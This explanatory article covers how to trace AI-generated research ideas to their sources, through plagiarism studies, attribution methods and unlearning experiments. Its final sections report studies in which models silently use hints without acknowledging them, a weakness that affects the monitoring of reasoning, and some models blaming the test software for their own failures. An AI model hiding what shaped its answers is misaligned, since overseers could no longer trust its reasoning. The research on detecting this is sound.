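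The experts examined 50 documents about language-model research. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them with the Stanford system, which retrieves related papers, has Claude 3.5 Sonnet write hundreds of ideas, expands the distinct ones and ranks them in a tournament. Developers had already chosen the other 14 as showcase examples. Four came from the Stanford group and ten from The AI Scientist, a system that also runs experiments and writes papers. A score of 5 meant the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant much of it combined two or three earlier methods. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed.

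The source authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The share rises to 36% if claims whose source authors didn't respond are included. With only 50 documents, the 24% figure is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 37%. The showcased examples were no better than the rest, since they accounted for 5 of the 12 confirmed cases.

A Stanford example, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed a way to measure how unsure a language model is of its answer. Each step corresponded to a step in a 2023 paper but had a new name. For example, the paper's weighted adjacency matrix became a "resonance graph".

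Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the model may have learned to disguise existing work. A simpler explanation is that a prompt asking for novel ideas encourages novel names. Some of the methods may also be natural next steps that a model could reach without copying. The system's search results would show whether it had retrieved the matching paper before writing the proposal.

Instructions to presume plagiarism may also have made the experts too suspicious. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by two points or more. But experts with limited time will have missed some sources. Nobody scored human-written proposals in the same way, so the study can't show that models borrow more than people do.

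Automatic checks did little to catch plagiarism. The Stanford system's check removes only about 1% of proposals, and every document that scored 5 had passed a similar check. In a larger test, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 published papers as new proposals. The table shows the percentage that two models identified as plagiarised.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
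|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models usually recognised the match once they had the right paper, so finding that paper was the harder part. Two other tools, OpenScholar and the commercial service Turnitin, detected plagiarism in none of the 36 proposals they checked. But every proposal in the test was plagiarised, so the figures don't measure how often a checker would wrongly flag an original one.

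The copied methods came from published papers and most presumably worked, so these cases aren't repeats of failures. But Gupta and Pruthi also found that the titles of the model's proposals varied only about three-quarters as much as those of human papers. If many laboratories use the same model and none publishes its failures, they may all run the same failed experiment.

Si and colleagues later had 43 researchers carry out proposals written by a model or by people, each spending more than 100 hours on one. Once the results were in, ratings fell further for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. However, a disappointing result doesn't show whether another group had already found the same thing.

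### The co-scientist and the borrowed tails

A model can seem to have come up with a correct idea on its own when the idea's source is in the prompt. In February 2025 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, said that Google's Co-Scientist had taken two days to reach a conclusion that took his team about ten years. According to Sözcü's *Yapay zekadan hızlı çözüm! Bilim insanlarının yıllarını alan sonuca iki günde ulaştı*, a Turkish report of his BBC interview, the team had not published its idea anywhere. He emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and the company said no.

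The idea concerns phage satellites, pieces of DNA that depend on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. The satellites that Penadés studied make their own heads but no tails. Each kind of tail attaches only to certain bacteria, yet nearly identical satellites are found in quite different bacterial species. His team's unpublished experiments had shown that the heads can join with tails from different phages, and that these hybrids can carry the satellite's DNA into new species.

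Co-Scientist is a group of agents built on Google's Gemini models that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Users can give it anything from a one-sentence goal to hundreds of earlier papers, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025). Penadés's team asked Co-Scientist why these satellites occur in so many species, and its top-ranked hypothesis was that the satellites use tails from a variety of phages.

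New Scientist then reported that the material the team had supplied included its own 2023 paper, whose title includes the finding that these satellites steal phage tails to spread. In 2023 the researchers thought that a satellite could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. The remaining step was to drop that assumption, and the question of how the satellites reach other species pointed in that direction. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published in separate pieces, which the system had put together.

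His reply describes a mixture of copying and independent inference. The idea of stealing tails came from a paper in the context, but the idea of a wider choice of tails had apparently not been published. That inference may have been easier for the system than for the team, because a model that overlooked the supposed limit wouldn't have needed a reason to reject it. A test that removed the 2023 paper would have to keep it out of web searches as well as the prompt, and Gemini might still have learned its contents in training.

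According to Sözcü, Penadés also said that the system had offered an idea his team had never considered and had since begun to study. The idea is untested, so it is less impressive than a confirmed one, but it couldn't have come from the team's files.

### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

In September 2026, a biologist raised a question about Claude similar to one mathematicians had just raised about OpenAI's tools. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a discovery that Claude made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic had asked Claude to search public databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

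In 21 hours, about 950 agents collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on the best 20. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA of certain phages, next to the genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the phage system does. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that each repeat is about 200 letters of genetic code long and that Anthropic's scientists detected short RNA copies of the repeats during a phage infection.

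Anthropic named the enzyme system ART. The company acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, and claimed only that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen disputes even that. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports his claim that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. The group had not published any of this, but he told elDiarioAR (*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*) that Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators.

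Mestre called the two results "essentially the same finding" but said he couldn't demonstrate that Anthropic had taken his work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists had a larger role in guiding the search than the announcement suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

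According to The Insider, Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. Outsiders can't check the last two statements. In August 2025 the company had changed its terms to allow training on chats from personal accounts, including paid ones, unless the user opted out. Without knowing Mestre's account type and settings, we can't tell whether the terms allowed training on his chats.

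Anyone who examines that stretch of DNA in the public databases can find the repeats, so the shared pattern is only weak evidence of copying. ElDiarioAR overlooks these databases when it states that Claude could have got the information only from Mestre's private material.

The choice of where to look could be more informative. If the agents had drawn 20 of their 3,500 candidates at random, a particular system would have had a 0.6% chance of being included. But they were looking for oddities, and a long row of repeats would stand out to both a biologist and a model. Mestre also says that his group had analysed the same data, from a 2022 experiment, that Anthropic says Claude found by itself. This overlap is weaker evidence of copying if few suitable data sets existed, and it is no evidence if there was only one, because both would have had to use it.

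Their interpretations differ. Mestre classes the enzymes as retrons, a known family that makes DNA from an RNA template, and says they are nothing like CRISPR. If Claude had learned from his drafts, one might expect its reports to include some of that interpretation, although a model can retain a fact without the explanation that came with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a Stanford team had also independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Independent discovery is more plausible when several groups are studying such similar systems.

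Repeating this search would take much less computation than repeating the Navier–Stokes effort. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that it used about 210 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the output that OpenAI's agents produced. Anthropic could publish the prompts, and another laboratory could run them on a different company's model, which is unlikely to have trained on Mestre's sessions with Claude. If that model also put ART among its best candidates in most runs, the discovery could be explained without the private drafts, though Claude could still have used them.

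## Tracing an idea to the training data, and withholding it

Repeating a search with another company's model is only a rough test of where an idea came from, because the two models differ in far more than one set of documents. Researchers who have the training data can test a suspected source more directly. They can use training data attribution, which tries to identify the documents that contributed to an output, or they can see what a model does without those documents.

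### Searching for the same words

The simplest search looks for passages that appear word for word in both the model's output and its training data. Outsiders can do this only when a developer publishes all the data, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, on which one of these models was trained.

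Reading that much text for every answer would take far too long, so the tool uses infini-gram, a search engine that lists every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow it. Positions followed by the same words are next to each other, like dictionary entries that start with the same letters. The search engine can therefore find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries.

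1. Starting from each token, find the longest run of tokens that also appears in the training data. Discard any run that lies inside a longer one.
2. Keep the most distinctive runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. Long runs of rare words count as the most distinctive.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each run.
4. Rank the documents by how many telling words they share with the question and answer as a whole.

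Even a distinctive match with the training data may not be the result of copying. When OLMo solved a 2024 AIME problem, it wrote a line calculating the number of ways to choose four things from ten, which is 10!/(4! × 6!) = 210. The same line appears in the training data, but anyone who uses the standard formula would write something very similar. Liu and colleagues warn that the documents their tool finds may not have caused the output.

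The search also misses copies with small changes. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* described a line of Java that used the path p1 where it should have used p2. If a model wrote the same bug but called the path "left", the match would break wherever the new name appeared. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top.

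An analogy may share no wording with its source. A model that used Kempe's colour swaps to rearrange a school timetable would write about teachers and classrooms, so searching the training data for its sentences wouldn't find a page on map colouring. An empty result makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but it can't show that the model found the approach independently.

### How influence functions work

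Influence functions estimate a training document's effect on a model's output without comparing the wording of the two. They predict how the loss on the output would change if the document had counted slightly more in training. A lower loss means the model gives the output a higher probability.

Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over N documents. Giving one document x a small extra weight ε changes the quantity that training minimises to

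(1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, θ) + ε L(x, θ).

The calculation has four steps.

1. Find the gradient of the document's loss, ∇L(x, θ). This is a list showing how fast that loss changes as each weight of the model changes.
2. Multiply it by −H⁻¹. The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves. The result shows how the best weights would move as ε increases. They move least in directions where the rest of the data holds them firmly in place.
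3. Find the gradient of the loss on the output, ∇f(θ).
4. Multiply the lists from steps 2 and 3 entry by entry and add up the products.

In symbols, the influence is

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

A negative I(x) means giving the document more weight would have made the output more probable. Removing the document corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted change in the output's loss is −I(x)/N.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, and each document has a number a and a loss of ½(θ − a)², which pulls the weight towards a. With four documents whose numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the best weight is their average, 3. Suppose the loss on the output is ½(θ − 5)², which equals 2 at that weight. The gradient there is 3 − 6 = −3 for the document whose number is 6, and 3 − 5 = −2 for the output. H is 1, so the document's influence is −(−2) × 1 × (−3) = −6.

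The formula predicts that removing this document would raise the output's loss by 6/4 = 1.5, from 2 to 3.5. Retraining on the other three documents gives a weight of 2 and a loss of 4.5. The formula correctly predicts an increase but underestimates it, because removing a quarter of the data isn't a slight change. Removing one document among billions is a slight change, but large models introduce other errors. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

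### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied influence functions to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line. Going through all the pretraining data for a single question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining itself, so the researchers ranked a sample of 5 million documents by their influence on each answer.

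For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The researchers did find steps of the answers to 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions elsewhere in the sample, but those documents had little influence.

For mathematics questions, the influential documents often showed a procedure instead. Text or code giving the formula for a slope, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), was among the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question usually influenced others with different numbers. Different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

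If a model learns a procedure this way, it can misapply the procedure without having read an example of the mistake. Thousands of pages that correctly add the prices of two items could lead a model to add two distances that share part of a route, which counts the shared part twice.

The evidence for this way of learning is limited to very easy mathematics. The calculation also left out the later fine-tuning stage and the model's attention layers. Documents outside the sample might contain the answers and have more influence than any inside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant. In the larger model, the top documents held a slightly greater share of the total influence for mathematics than for facts. This fits their account less well, though the difference may be noise.

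*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) supports the idea with an experiment that changed the training data. Pretraining on text generated by simple algorithms improved particular skills in algorithmic reasoning.

*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA3-8B on mathematics and code, then traced its reasoning to training examples. Most of the examples that helped with mathematics were mathematical, but code examples also helped. The method can score separate passages of an example, such as one in which the writer checks a result. But it identifies examples that make correct answers more probable. To learn where a failed approach came from, researchers would have to identify the examples that make the wrong answer more probable.

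### Checking the estimates by retraining

An influence score predicts how a model would differ if a document were left out of its training data, and the direct check is to train a model without that document. One run isn't enough, because randomness in training also changes the result. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that the effect of leaving out a document has to be averaged over many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) did this for the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Testing the removal of 50 training examples took 2,550 runs, because each of 50 random seeds needed one model trained on all the data and 50 models that each left out one example.

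A more common check removes many documents at once. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes the procedure. Researchers train perhaps 100 models, each on a random half of the data. They predict each model's output from the influence scores of the documents in its half, then compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. A correlation of 1 means the scores put the models in exactly the right order.

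The correlation can understate how good the scores are. If half the variation among the retrained models came from chance, even perfect predictions would reach a correlation of only about 0.71. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for this.

Such checks take hundreds or thousands of training runs, according to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), so researchers usually do them on small models. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) presents a method for large language models but checks it by retraining GPT-2. Ruis and colleagues retrained a model with 7 billion weights, but only on its fine-tuning data. The model's accuracy fell further when they removed the most influential documents than when they removed the same number at random.

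Influence scores can find sources that word matching would miss. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), researchers removed up to 100 documents, about 0.6% of the training set, and retrained the model from scratch. The loss on the original model's output rose more when a gradient-based method chose the documents than when a standard word-matching formula did. They tested this on only four passages.

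Failed approaches are likely to be harder to trace than the passages in these tests. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that attribution gets worse when the training set contains redundant documents or distractors. For a famous failed proof, the training set would contain both, since many pages repeat the proof and many others discuss the same problem without mentioning it.

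A model may also pick up an idea during reinforcement learning, when it trains on its own attempts. If it learned a strategy from a lucky success at this stage, a search of the pretraining data wouldn't reveal that. *RL-IF* (2026) extends influence functions to reinforcement learning, but its retraining tests used simulated walking robots.

### Training with and without a document

*Counterfactual memorisation* avoids estimates by comparing models that trained on a document with models that didn't. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines it for a document x as

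mem(x) = average of M(x) over models trained with x − average of M(x) over models trained without x,

where M(x) measures how well a model does on x, such as the share of its tokens that the model predicts correctly. Researchers don't need a new set of models for every document. If they train many models on random halves of the data, each document will be in about half of them.

Suppose that models trained on an advertisement correctly predict 80% of the digits in its telephone number, while models not trained on it predict 10%, the rate expected from guessing. The difference is 0.70. For a common proverb, the figures might be 95% and 93%, a difference of only 0.02. The larger difference indicates that the models memorised the telephone number, even though they predict the proverb more accurately.

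The same comparison works for an approach if M is the share of runs that use it. But copies of the source can hide its effect. Suppose three pages set out the same flawed proof, and a model repeats the proof in 40% of runs if it trained on at least one of them, and never otherwise. If three-quarters of the models that didn't train on the first page trained on at least one of the other two, models without the first page repeat the proof in 30% of runs on average. The measured difference for the first page is then only 10 percentage points, although the three pages together cause every repeat.

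Researchers therefore have to withhold all pages that contain an idea, including paraphrases and translations. Finding them all is difficult, and training pairs of large models is expensive, so some researchers instead withhold everything written after a certain date.

### Models that stop at a date

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. If the training data contains no later text, the model can't have learned from it an approach that first appeared after 1930.

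The published results come from a simpler test in which models trained on old text wrote programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. The researchers put a few example programs in the context and gave the models 100 attempts at each problem. The only correct solutions were one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. That takes some idea of what reversing means, but the rest of the solution came from the context.

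A model this weak may fail to reinvent something because the task is too hard for it. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on web pages. The twin partially checks for this lack of ability. If it can't explain how Turing's machine works after training on text that describes the machine, we can conclude very little from the older model's failure to invent it. The two models' training texts also differ in quality. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

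Knowledge from after the cutoff also leaks into the training data. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details of the Second World War. This happens when a modern document is dated too early or an old one has a modern introduction. The researchers used a filter to remove such text, but it missed some. They then used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers during later training, which they acknowledge gave it some modern habits. An earlier version wrote in listicles after this stage.

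*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. The test works only if the model can answer questions about earlier events, since a model that answers every history question wrong would appear to have no leaks.

A model's training data may also contain little about a date before its cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese whose data ends in 1840. The model predicted descriptions of later years less well, but the decline was gradual and began before 1840. The court chronicles that make up much of the model's later material end in 1820.

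Even with a perfect cutoff date, the training data still includes earlier work towards a discovery. *GPT-1905*, a model with 3.3 billion weights, was trained on text from before Albert Einstein published special relativity. Hendrik Lorentz had already published most of the theory's central equations by 1904, with a different interpretation, so a model that wrote them down might only be repeating him. The person who writes the question also knows which discovery the model is supposed to make, and can reveal it in the wording.

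Date-limited models could be especially useful for testing whether models copy a refuted approach. Researchers could train one model on text up to 1878, the year before Kempe published his proof, another on text up to 1889, the year before Heawood refuted it, and a third on text up to 1900. If the first model made Kempe's mistake as often as the second, copying his proof couldn't be the main cause. If the third made it less often than the second, that would suggest the refutation helped. Current date-limited models are probably too weak to attempt the proof, and few texts of the period discussed it.

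Models with more recent cutoffs can be trained on much more scientific text. *SciTBERT* (2026) provides a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained from scratch on papers, patents and web pages. Each model's list of word pieces also comes only from text of its period, since a piece for a term coined later would reveal that term. These models fill in missing words and can't write a proof, but researchers could use them to measure how predictable the wording of a new result was the year before it appeared.

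### Unlearning a known result

Researchers can try to remove one result from an existing model, instead of training a new one, and see whether the model finds the result again. Yang (2025) proposed this as a test of discovery in *Unlearning as Ablation*. Researchers would remove the result along with paraphrases, supporting lemmas and any chain of facts that leads to it. They would then check for traces and ask the model to derive the result from permitted axioms and tools. A proof checker or software tests would judge the answer. Yang reported no experiments but suggested the Knuth–Morris–Pratt (KMP) algorithm, a fast way to find a word in a text, as one possible target.

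In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on KMP and 19 other algorithms. For each algorithm, they used reinforcement learning to train three open models to stop discussing it. Another model rewarded answers that were readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. They then gave the retrained models programming problems that required the algorithm. The models could run code, and after a failed submission they received comments from a second copy of the same model. The table shows the percentage of 128 attempts that succeeded for two of the models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Google's Gemma-4-12B.

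| Algorithm | Qwen, no hint | Qwen, step-by-step hint | Gemma, no hint | Gemma, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane (largest sum of neighbouring numbers) | 96.1 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.2 |
| Dijkstra (shortest route) | 55.5 | 85.9 | 88.3 | 100.0 |
| Prim (cheapest network joining all points) | 0.0 | 100.0 | 3.1 | 93.8 |
| KMP (finding a word in a text) | 0.0 | 56.2 | 0.0 | 85.9 |
| Strassen (fast matrix multiplication) | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |

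Before unlearning, both models could solve almost all the problems. Afterwards, there were 9 of the 20 algorithms that none of the three models found without a hint. In one failed attempt at Dijkstra's algorithm, Qwen kept using strategies that were too slow. Without comments on their failed submissions, the models wrote less in each round and sometimes wrote that the testing software was at fault. The comments raised Qwen's average success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, but Qwen still found only half the algorithms.

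Zhao and colleagues treat the success rates as an approximate upper bound on the models' ability to invent the algorithms, since some knowledge may survive unlearning. About 28% of Qwen's test answers still showed knowledge of Dijkstra's algorithm, so some of its successes with that algorithm may have been recall. None of its test answers showed knowledge of Kadane's algorithm, and it still succeeded in 96% of attempts. This looks more like independent search, but a model that has learned not to discuss an algorithm may still write it in code.

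The success rates could also be too low, because unlearning may discourage a model from using the algorithm even when it could have worked it out. The results with hints show that the models could still follow a description of the algorithm, but not whether unlearning made them worse at finding it themselves. This may have happened with Prim's algorithm, which has almost the same structure as Dijkstra's. The models still had Dijkstra's when they unlearned Prim's, yet they almost never found Prim's without detailed hints.

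Unlearning sometimes damaged unrelated skills. After Gemma unlearned an algorithm that reverses a step in file compression, its score on the 2025 AIME fell from 82.2% to 45.6%. But general damage doesn't explain every failure. After Qwen unlearned Strassen's algorithm, it never found the algorithm without detailed hints, even though its AIME score barely changed (from 81.3% to 81.1%).

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues stopped the models from writing the algorithm's name but did not change their weights. They tested four reasoning models, two of them with around 30 billion weights. Success rates fell by 23 percentage points on average, which suggests that writing the name helps a model recall the method. However, the models still solved 92.5% of the algorithms at least once, compared with 98.8% without the ban. Banning other common technical words would show how much of the drop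 comes just from having to avoid a term.

None of these experiments tested a failed approach. Researchers could make a model unlearn Kempe's proof and see whether it still makes the same mistake. The model would have to retain the general technique of swapping colours, which other proofs use. If the mistake disappeared, researchers would also need to check that the model could still attempt the problem.

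Instead of removing ideas from the training data, researchers can invent new problems. *Unsatz* (2026) generates artificial systems whose laws agents must work out by experiment. The best of nine models solved 48 of 80. No paper describes these systems, so the models can't have copied a finished answer, though they could use general methods from training. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead turn known discoveries into puzzles without the usual technical terms, but a strong model might still recognise the discoveries.

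### What an outside auditor could do

Most of these methods require data or weights that commercial laboratories keep secret. An auditor who can only send a model questions can still estimate when its training data ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) does this by looking for dates at which the accuracy of a model's answers about events changes. For DeepSeek-V3-0324, whose developer gave no date, it estimated July 2024. For Claude Sonnet 4, it found two changes, in February 2023 and December 2024. Anthropic gave January 2025 as the end date, and the model's own answer was April 2024. If an earlier attempt first appeared well after the estimated date, the model probably didn't learn it in pretraining, although it could have found it online.

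Searching the training data would reveal more. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, a neutral auditor could choose distinctive phrases and formulas from Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts and have OpenAI search its training data for them, so neither side would have to hand everything to the other. The auditor should add similar phrases from documents that OpenAI never had, to see how often the search finds matches by chance. A match would show that the text was in the data but not that the model used it. Finding no match would be weaker evidence, because the data might contain a version of the drafts paraphrased by another model.

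An auditor who could also run calculations on the weights could compare the influence of the suspected documents with that of similar ones. This would take far less computation than ranking billions of documents, but it would still have the weaknesses of influence scores in large models.

Saved copies of the model from different stages of training would allow a stronger test. If the suspected documents entered only in the last stage, the laboratory could go back to the copy saved just before it, repeat that stage without the documents, and run the original and retrained models on the problem many times. This would cost much less than training from the beginning. The auditor would need to know that no earlier stage contained the same material.

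All of this depends on the laboratory giving the auditor the complete data. When it trains a model, a laboratory could publish a cryptographic hash of the training files, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files but reveals nothing useful about their contents. An auditor could later use the hash to check that the files they received are the same ones, but would still need the training logs to confirm that the model had trained on nothing else.

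## What reasoning traces can show

An auditor needs a laboratory's cooperation to search its training data or retrain its models. A reasoning trace is often easier to get, because many open models display everything they write before the answer. If a model proposed Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem, a reader could find where the idea first appeared in the trace.

### Signs of recall and signs of search

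The clearest sign of copying in a reasoning trace is a citation. A model that writes "Kempe swapped colours here in 1879" and then swaps colours evidently has information about Kempe's proof, but it may have derived the swap before connecting it to Kempe. A missing citation is even weaker evidence of independent search, since a model may reproduce a known approach without naming its source.

Early commitment also suggests recall. If the colour swap appears in the second sentence of the trace and no other approach follows, the model didn't search for the method in the trace. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a way to measure when a model commits, by cutting the trace after each step, making the model answer immediately and finding the point after which the answer stops changing. But a problem with one obvious approach also leads to early commitment.

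Signs of search in a reasoning trace include options that the model raised and dropped for stated reasons, checks that changed its course, and recovery from dead ends. Suppose the model tries to add countries to the map one at a time, gets stuck on a country with five neighbours, tests a colour swap on a small map and then revises the swap. A model can write such a trace without searching, because it can learn the style from the many forum posts in which people try approaches and abandon them. It might also be retelling the history of a known proof, including the failed attempts. Some recoveries also achieve nothing, as when a looping model reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake.

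A check in a reasoning trace is most convincing as evidence of independent search when the model couldn't have known the result in advance, as with a long computer calculation, and changes its method because of the result. Even then, the new method may come from memory.

Traces can also be incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) describes models that made errors and corrected them without saying so, or took illogical shortcuts on problems from the Putnam, a hard university mathematics contest. An unstated correction could remove the mistake that would have linked a solution to an earlier attempt.

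### Fourteen mathematicians read o3-mini

*Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025) reports what 14 mathematicians found when they rated 29 unedited reasoning traces and looked for such signs. OpenAI gave Epoch AI the traces, which show its model o3-mini-high working on FrontierMath problems. The model reached the right answer in 13 of the 29.

The mathematicians agreed that the model knew a great deal. In about 66% of the traces, they rated it at least 3 out of 5 for finding relevant mathematical results, even where the problem's author had hidden which techniques were needed. But about 75% of the traces contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms or formulas. The model also tended to guess a pattern from quick experiments and use it without trying to prove it.

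One mathematician wrote that the model had "a small number of its favourite ideas" and made no real progress once it had tried them. This resembles the Einstellung effect in Luchins's water-jar experiments, where people kept using a method they had practised even when a simpler one would work. The pattern suggests habits learned from many problems more than copying from any particular attempt.

o3-mini is now an old model, and the ratings say little about current ones. OpenAI ran the model and didn't share all the traces. Nobody rated human working in the same way, so we can't tell whether specialists also return to a few favourite ideas. Ho and colleagues also note that they didn't examine whether the traces were faithful, meaning whether they reflected the computation that produced the answers.

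Larger studies have coded such signs more systematically, but mainly to compare right answers with wrong ones. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) scored human and model traces for 28 elements of reasoning. Verification took up 2.1 percentage points less of the models' incorrect traces than of their correct ones. Nobody knows whether the same coding could separate copied solutions from independent ones, because testing this would require traces whose origin the researchers already knew.

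### Do models admit to using a hint?

Researchers can create traces of known origin by supplying the source themselves. In 2025 a team at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward one option. If a model switched to that option, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the team checked whether the trace acknowledged it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

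Young repeated the test on 12 open models, using six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. Overall rates of acknowledging the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. One kind of hint made it look as if the model had given a certain answer earlier in the conversation. Of the six, this hint is the most similar to a prior attempt in the context, and models acknowledged it least often, in 35.5% of cases.

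Faithfulness rates depend heavily on the scoring method. Young found that three automatic methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. In 2026, an automated research system at Redwood Research ran the test on 30 models, following experiments designed by people, and could not reproduce the published DeepSeek-R1 figures. The rate was close to Anthropic's when Claude 3 Opus judged the traces, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same traces far more faithful.

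Redwood Research also found that all 30 models acknowledged hints more often when the hints were wrong. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it was still 19 after the researchers dropped questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without help. If this holds for research problems, models would be more likely to mention a source when copying a mistake than when copying a sound idea. But the comparison rests on few correct hints per model, and choosing an option is very different from adopting a strategy.

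*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a reasoning trace can leave out a hint and still be accurate in what it does include. A model might lean towards an option because of a hint and still write down the arguments that persuaded it. But someone trying to establish where an idea came from needs the source that the trace leaves out.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

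A hint such as "the answer is A" requires no working, so a model can use it without writing out any reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) tests hints that are harder to use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, chose mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten trials. It added clues that the model had to decipher, such as a sum or a puzzle hidden in an email.

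METR measured faithfulness using a strict definition, which required the model to acknowledge that it was using a clue, and a relaxed one, which only required it to show every major step. If the clue was "7 + 8 × 2", a model that worked out 16 and then 23, but claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream, would pass the relaxed test and fail the strict one.

METR found only three runs that plausibly failed the relaxed test, out of 21,272 in which the model couldn't use the clue without written reasoning. Models often failed the strict test even on difficult clues. Another model, which saw the problem and the trace but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. METR used an unusual prompt to make models rely on the clues, and this prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often.

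*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) found much the same with 11 newer models. They silently followed simple wrong hints 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose the same option without a hint. For hints that required calculation, the largest difference was about 5 points. Some models may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't decipher them, so the result doesn't show that they would have disclosed using them.

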